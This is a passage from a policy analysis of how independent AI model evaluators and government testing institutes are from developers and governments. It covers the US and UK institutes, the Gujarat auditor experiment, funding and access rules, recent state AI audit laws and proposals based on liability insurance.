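At least part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it, whereas American developers share unreleased models with the centre voluntarily and presumably expect discretion. The pattern also predates the halt, since the centre's earlier assessments, in September 2025 and May 2026, were of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The June instruction may therefore have changed less for the public than the headlines suggested.

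Government officials said they worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers could copy the methods in a detailed account of how a model broke into a network, and a ranking would show them which model to use. Budd, a Republican, accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

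This is a good reason to withhold methods, and sometimes names. It is a weaker reason to withhold scores, since the Kimi K3 report gave scores for unnamed American models without any obvious harm. Khanna, a Democrat, complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan directs it to publish them "as appropriate". Security can't explain that omission, because knowing that a chatbot avoids a political subject doesn't help an attacker. A staff shortage might explain it, but outsiders can only guess, because the government has kept so much of the new process confidential, as Tucker (2026) reported in August in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

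### Britain's institute and its ministers

For most of its existence, UK AISI belonged to a department that also promoted the AI industry. Peter Kyle defended changing "Safety" to "Security" in its name on the grounds that the new name better described its existing work, but the change could narrow what the institute takes on later. A hiring system that rejects women, or a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, fits less easily under "security" than under "safety".

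This was ordinary political control, since a minister who answered to Parliament set the priorities openly and explained them in a signed letter. Someone can think the choice was bad without thinking it corrupt. The same applies to much of the criticism of the American centre's first change of name, which Carvao (2025) saw as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. A new government is entitled to make that shift, but it should not keep presenting the centre's results as if nothing had changed.

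Responsibility for UK AISI has since moved towards the Prime Minister's office, just as CAISSI's officials have moved towards the White House. The British move followed a public announcement. It doesn't remove the conflict between promoting and overseeing AI, because a prime minister wants economic growth at least as much as a technology department does. But the institute seems to have gained from being closer to the Prime Minister. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, and that the institute contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISSI with none. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, so its position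 in government doesn't fully explain this difference. That position also didn't protect it when Washington asked American developers to withhold new models.

### Close control or independence

The best argument for bringing CAISSI closer to the president is that its tests don't protect anyone if the people in power ignore them. In June, when it was further away, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Transformer found that the centre had apparently tested the model days earlier, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Being closer might also bring the centre more money. And restricting a model affects jobs, alliances and defence as well as safety, which the testers weren't elected to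 weigh against each other.

The same episode is also an argument for making oversight bodies independent. By Transformer's account, the outcome depended on rivalry among people with influence over the president, including several business leaders. Staff working amid that rivalry will learn which findings are welcome, and they have already seen one director leave after four days. Governments also want their own AI policy to look successful, a motive that companies lack. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

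These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different stages. Elected officials should decide what to do about a dangerous model, and testers should decide how to report what they found. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. That agency is also part of the executive branch, so a government can evidently run a testing body and still let it publish routinely. However, only a law would stop a later president from ending the practice.

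### When the supplier is also the boss

The first part of Thompson's test is easy to apply to CAISSI, because public money and political backing are institutional gains. The second part is of very little use, because White House officials get better access to the centre than other people do, but so do superiors in any organisation. The third part is whether the connection tends to undermine legitimate procedures, and the centre has few settled procedures to undermine, since the executive decides what it may publish.

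Thompson designed the test for an outside supplier who has to obtain influence over an institution. A president doesn't have to obtain influence over an executive agency, because a president can give it orders. If the White House told the centre to delete an accurate finding because it was embarrassing, that would be an abuse of power, and we wouldn't need to find an exchange between the two to say so.

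The test becomes useful again if a private interest is influencing the government. Suppose a developer's executives raise money for a governing party, and ministers listen to them sympathetically and then steer the state's testers away from the developer's weakest product. The testers keep their budget and may never meet anyone from the company. This is an example of what Thompson first called mediated corruption, in which influence passes through political practices that are otherwise legitimate.

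The public record doesn't show that AI developers got CAISSI to stop publishing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, called for a stronger centre a week before news of the halt. The administration targeted Anthropic more often than it favoured it. OpenAI's public position can't establish what the whole industry wanted in private, but it is evidence against the idea that developers were behind the halt.

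Political control of CAISI is a clear structural risk, but nobody has measured a distortion in its findings. UK AISI tests some of the same models, so an inquiry with access to both institutes' internal reports could check whether CAISI had become milder than UK AISI about American models but not about Chinese ones. Differences in method would probably affect the results for both groups, so a gap for American models alone would suggest political influence.

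## Rules that reduce dependence, and the evidence for them

As Thompson argued about campaign money, a reformer who forbids a gain that an institution needs must find another source for it. An evaluator that may not take developers' fees needs other income, and an institute that refuses models offered as a favour has nothing to test unless it has a legal right to them. Most of the serious remedies therefore try to change who supplies the money, models or staff, or to stop the supplier from withdrawing them after a bad report.

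### What disclosure can do

Disclosure warns people about the dependence without removing it. It is easy, and it would have helped readers of OpenAI's first FrontierMath score. But two experiments suggest that people use such warnings badly.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and got advice from other students who had examined it closely. Advisers whose pay depended on the guesser's accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more from a high guess suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the guesser had been warned, or they may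 have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and who had funded it. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Some distrust of sponsored trials is reasonable, given what the Cochrane review found about them, but company funding reduced the doctors' trust in rigorous trials as much as in weak ones.

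Judging a jar of coins is very different from writing a professional report under one's own name, and neither experiment involved AI. Still, if a footnote discloses a developer's payment, some readers will ignore it and others will distrust a good evaluation. Disclosure is more useful to researchers, who could use it to measure whether payment changes results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that different funding can make auditors more accurate comes from the state of Gujarat in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator. The dirtier factories in Gujarat had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

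This system already had strict rules on paper. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

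- They assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

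The repeat measurements also showed how often auditors misreported pollution under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories that still chose their own auditors met the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

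The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the factories where the central fund paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

Factories that had to accept an assigned auditor also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other factories about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely, sometimes by cutting off their electricity.

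### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it offers some clues. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Every assigned auditor got the new pay scheme at once, so attributing the jump to pay relies on assumptions about trends over time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at ordinary factories after engineers had checked one of their readings there.

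Each part probably depends on the others to work. If nobody checks the readings, a factory can secretly pay the auditor on top of the fixed fee. Checks are a weak deterrent if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

The earlier example of an evaluator hoping for a renewal shows why. With a 10% chance of discovery, softening a report was profitable unless discovery would cost the evaluator more than $6 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 20% would lower that threshold to $3 million, which might still not deter a small firm with little to lose. If someone else assigned the next evaluation without regard to the last report, the evaluator would gain nothing by softening it.

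The Gujarat result may not carry over fully to AI. Auditors there were dishonestly inventing numbers. The experiment didn't test whether the reforms would change an evaluator's sincere but convenient judgement. Pollutants also have legal limits and a standard method of measurement, whereas two good evaluators can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Repeat tests would work best for numerical results, such as how often a model completes a cyberattack, and the second evaluator would need the same access to the same version of the model. The Gujarat regulator could also punish the companies it oversaw, which gave those companies a reason to care about an accurate report. The American and British testing institutes don't have that power.

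Random assignment is also harder with a small pool of evaluators. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks and two of them have worked for the developer, only one is left to assign. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose that a fund match evaluators to the work by competence and rotate assignments among those that qualify. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement.

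### Three ways to hold companies' money at a distance

The closest American model for a compulsory fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Companies and brokers must pay it a fee and face legal action if they refuse. The SEC approves its budget. The board can inspect a sample of audits and fine an audit firm that does bad work, without worrying that an angry company will stop paying.

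But the PCAOB's fee pays only for the overseer. Listed companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt this. A PCAOB for AI would protect the body that licenses evaluators but leave the evaluators as dependent on developers as before. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the compulsory fee to pay for the evaluations too.

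The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors. Because the two funders often want different answers, the institute has less reason to please either, though it would still be in difficulty if one of them left. An AI equivalent would also need a government that wanted something different from the companies, and a government promoting its national AI industry might not.

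Meta took a third approach with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends one early. Meta therefore can't take back the money or fire a member over a decision it dislikes. But it can decline to add more, and the board has no other source of funds. Meta announced another contribution in May 2026. Much like Calder with its five-year contract, the board is safe in the middle of a funding period and less so towards the end.

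Of the three, only the PCAOB has a funder that cannot withdraw, but a compulsory fee does not guarantee independence. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the FDA's user fees as a precedent, yet those fees made the agency dependent on the drug industry as a whole. The FDA's fees are renegotiated every five years, and a permanent power to collect them would reduce the industry's leverage. An AI fund would also have very few payers, who could lobby together to reduce the levy. Charging each of the six companies in the White House accord $20 million a year would raise $120 million, twelve times CAISSI's budget.

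A simpler option for occasional use is a review ordered by a regulator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays. When the authority appoints, the firm pays for an expert it didn't choose, and nobody has to set up a fund. This requires a regulator with legal powers, though, and a government would have to define when the regulator could order a review.

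### Legal access and the right to report a gap

A legal right of access to models can replace reliance on a developer's goodwill. The European Commission has this right for general-purpose models in certain situations. A broader right would need limits, because an evaluator could ask for far more than it needs, and a careless one could leak what it receives.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who want data from large online platforms must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose other data that would suffice. Kalkar and colleagues propose adapting this procedure for AI. The evaluator would write down in advance what it needs and why, and an independent arbitrator would settle disputes. Their proposal also includes vetting evaluators' security and keeping sensitive material in controlled rooms or systems. These measures would cost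 money and slow down testing. If arbitration took three weeks, the model might be on sale before the evaluator saw the material it requested.

Even when an evaluator has a legal right to evidence, some of it will be missing. Kalkar and colleagues describe an attempt to audit the computer system that Michigan's unemployment agency used. The agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for the data and could not give the state's auditors complete, credible and timely information. A developer might similarly refuse a request or never have collected what the evaluator needs.

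Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result of an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator plans ten checks and the developer withholds the material for three that it expects the model to fail. If the evaluator reports only the checks it completed, the model passes seven out of seven. If the evaluator must also list the three it couldn't carry out, readers know they are missing and the developer gains nothing by refusing.

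This rule takes little effort to adopt, and an evaluator could do so without waiting for a law. But a timid evaluator could avoid giving an unfavorable verdict by calling the evidence insufficient. A finding of insufficient evidence also has little force where a developer can release its model anyway.

The right to publish matters as much as access. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which evaluators would see an unredacted version of a developer's risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for California legislators, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review. Such a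 rule would remove the developer's veto but leave room for arguments about what counts as confidential, which was the main problem with METR's November report.

A publication rule can limit who sees the full report. Kalkar and colleagues would give it to the developer and the body that licenses evaluators, and give everyone else a short statement of the result and its limits. This protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but the public has to trust the licensing body to notice if the short statement is more favorable than the full report.

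### Recusal, waiting periods and pay

Recusal is the easiest staffing rule to adopt. An evaluator with shares in a developer can work on another company's model, if the team is big enough to replace them. Kalkar and colleagues would extend the idea to whole organisations by stopping IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. American law already bars financial auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. A ban on all consulting would prohibit an arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic, and might lead some large firms to choose consulting over evaluation.

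Waiting periods are more burdensome, and California's experience shows how easily they can be dropped. Its AB 1405, signed in September 2026, will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing an audit of it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which includes the bill's successive drafts, shows that the final law only forbids them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit.

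The final rule covers the clearest conflict, an auditor negotiating a salary with the company under review, but not an auditor who expects to apply there a month after the audit. The credit analysts who favoured their future employers did so during their last year in the job, so a rule that ends with the audit probably misses much of the problem.

However, a 12-month wait costs an evaluator $300,000 if the evaluator earns $150,000 and a developer would pay $450,000. Some good people would refuse to become evaluators on those terms, and the research on SEC lawyers and Moody's analysts suggests that others would have less reason to do outstanding work. A government could pay people during the wait, or apply it only to senior staff who decide a report's conclusions.

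Better pay would make leaving less attractive, but the evidence for it is mixed. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit. Higher wages gave officials more to lose if they were caught. This is an argument for combining higher pay for AI evaluators with checks on their work. To check the work, Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping test cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work, as forensic laboratories do.

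No public institute is likely to match what frontier developers pay. A smaller raise could still sway some people, particularly those who like the work but can't afford the difference in pay.

### Paid seats on committees

The obvious way to make standards committees less dependent on experts paid by their employers is to use public money to fund members who have no employer paying for their seat. If a seat costs €60,000 a year, as in the earlier example, ten seats would cost €600,000, or 1% of UK AISI's annual spending.

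More money would help the consumer, worker and other groups that the EU already supports send people to every meeting. It wouldn't give them a vote on the final standards, and it would make them depend on whoever awarded the grants. A funder could reduce that dependence by paying for a fixed term and letting the organisations choose their own representatives. Nobody has tested experimentally whether paid members change the text of a standard.

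A legislature can also reserve seats by law, as California nearly did with SB 813. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits, including one seat each for civil society, workers and an academic expert, and two for businesses. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That was a fair objection to the commission's size, but the legislature could have met it by adding specialist panels.

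The legislature dropped the commission instead. Under the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". The law provides no money for anyone to attend. Requiring engineers from competitors should stop one company from dominating, but it also guarantees the industry a place that workers and consumers don't have.

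### Independence by statute

A law can protect a testing body from the government in power by fixing its duties, its director's term and its budget. In the United States, a director's fixed term may now be hard to enforce. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. It cites *Loper Bright*, which ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove members of an independent commission.

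Congress could still require a centre such as CAISSI to publish its results. A president might dismiss the director, but the next director would have the same legal duty. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill released in June 2026, would have required the centre to publish periodic summaries of what private auditors found. Such summaries reveal common faults without helping an attacker. They also hide which company had each fault, so they would not have made up for CAISSI's silence about American models.

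Another option is to move oversight outside government. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees, as proof that a private body can set and enforce professional standards. Such a body would be exempt from federal salary caps and would not lose its director when White House policy changed. But voters couldn't remove its leaders either. It would also need a secure income, so a compulsory fee would probably have to be established first.

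Statutory independence has drawbacks even when it works. A protected director can be incompetent, or can keep testing for outdated dangers when ministers ask for other tests. A law that protected only the publication of results would avoid most of these problems.

### The current laws and proposals

American legislators have begun to write rules for private AI evaluators. The table compares three state laws, a bill in Congress and two proposals from outside government.

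| Law or proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes or sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | Usually the developer | The developer | Nobody has to publish them |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The law, for material the auditor reasonably needs | The developer publishes a summary; state officials can see the report |
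| Connecticut HB 5222 | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | Usually the company | The company, by volunteering | The company can use its verification in court |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | The developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The law, if the bill keeps the access rule in June's draft | The IVO reports to federal overseers |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Not covered in its four main recommendations | Not covered in its four main recommendations |
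| Compulsory liability insurance | Probably the insurer | The developer, through its premium | The developer, to get cover | Probably nobody, unless a law requires it |

None of the three state laws takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. Taking away that choice is how the Gujarat reform broke the link between a lenient report and future work.

California's SB 813 forbids an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on its findings, but it does not address the hope of another contract, which is an AI evaluator's main financial reason to be lenient. The law also requires the state to consider whether an IVO is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO must report each year any changes in its funding, which could show that it has come to rely on one customer.

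SB 813 also gives developers less legal protection than its first version did. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a bill that would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harms caused by a certified model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a later draft replaced this immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive.

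This retreat probably removed a serious risk. A legal shield makes a certificate valuable even if nobody believes it, just as regulation once made a AAA rating valuable to investors who doubted it. Developers would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Connecticut's pilot keeps a weaker form of this incentive, since verification can support a company's case in a lawsuit. But the state sets the risk standards and approves the IVOs, and a pilot with at most five IVOs will be easier to correct than a permanent system.

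Illinois has gone further on access. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes SB 315, signed on 6 July, as the first American state AI law to require independent audits. The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California briefing, the auditor must disclose its methods, its conflicts of interest and any material breach of the law that it found. The auditor must also be financially independent of frontier companies, as Kalkar and colleagues note, although a developer hires it every year.

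Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. A developer could pass by following a weak safety plan that it wrote itself. The audit is therefore better at detecting broken commitments than dangerous models, and it doesn't replace the kind of testing UK AISI does.

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. The draft it grew out of gave IVOs prompt access to unredacted records and staff, and protected them from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Small firms may need some protection to take on risky work, but this much would remove one of the few penalties for a careless report. Having Commerce issue the licences would also make evaluators depend on a department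 that promotes the industry.

In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups objected to compulsory audits because AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures and no framework for disciplining auditors. They have a point, since compulsory audits could create a rush of firms selling checklists before anyone knows which checks work. But a profession with no customers has little chance to develop standards, so waiting for it to mature could take a very long time. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a reasonable compromise if somebody uses the time to write standards.

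### A clearinghouse or an insurer

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal comes closest to the Gujarat design. A clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and assign the audits. But participation would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The clearinghouse would also have to keep enough developers happy to cover its costs, so it would depend on them much as auditors do when companies hire them directly. Reserving government contracts for participants might bring most companies in, but a compulsory fee would be more reliable.

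AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by underestimating it.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion and thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a full claim in a year. It needs a premium of at least $5 million to break even. If it charges $5 million and the true chance is 2%, the expected claim is $20 million, so the insurer loses $15 million a year on average. A developer can still shop around for the most generous insurer, but that insurer bears the loss if it underestimates the risk, whereas an IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

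This is an advantage, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor the assessor's motives. It works best for fairly common harms, because insurers can learn from past claims, and frontier AI has almost no record of catastrophic claims. An insurer also can't lose more than it has. If a disaster caused $100 billion of damage and the insurer had $10 billion, it would have no financial reason to account for the other $90 billion, so its premiums would be too low for the events that worry safety researchers most.

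Insurers would also ignore harms that nobody can successfully sue over, such as a small loss of privacy for millions of people. And they would have a commercial reason to keep their findings about a model secret, since a competitor could use them to set a better price. A government that chose insurance would still need to require insurers to publish their findings, and would probably need a public body to test for the rarest and largest risks.
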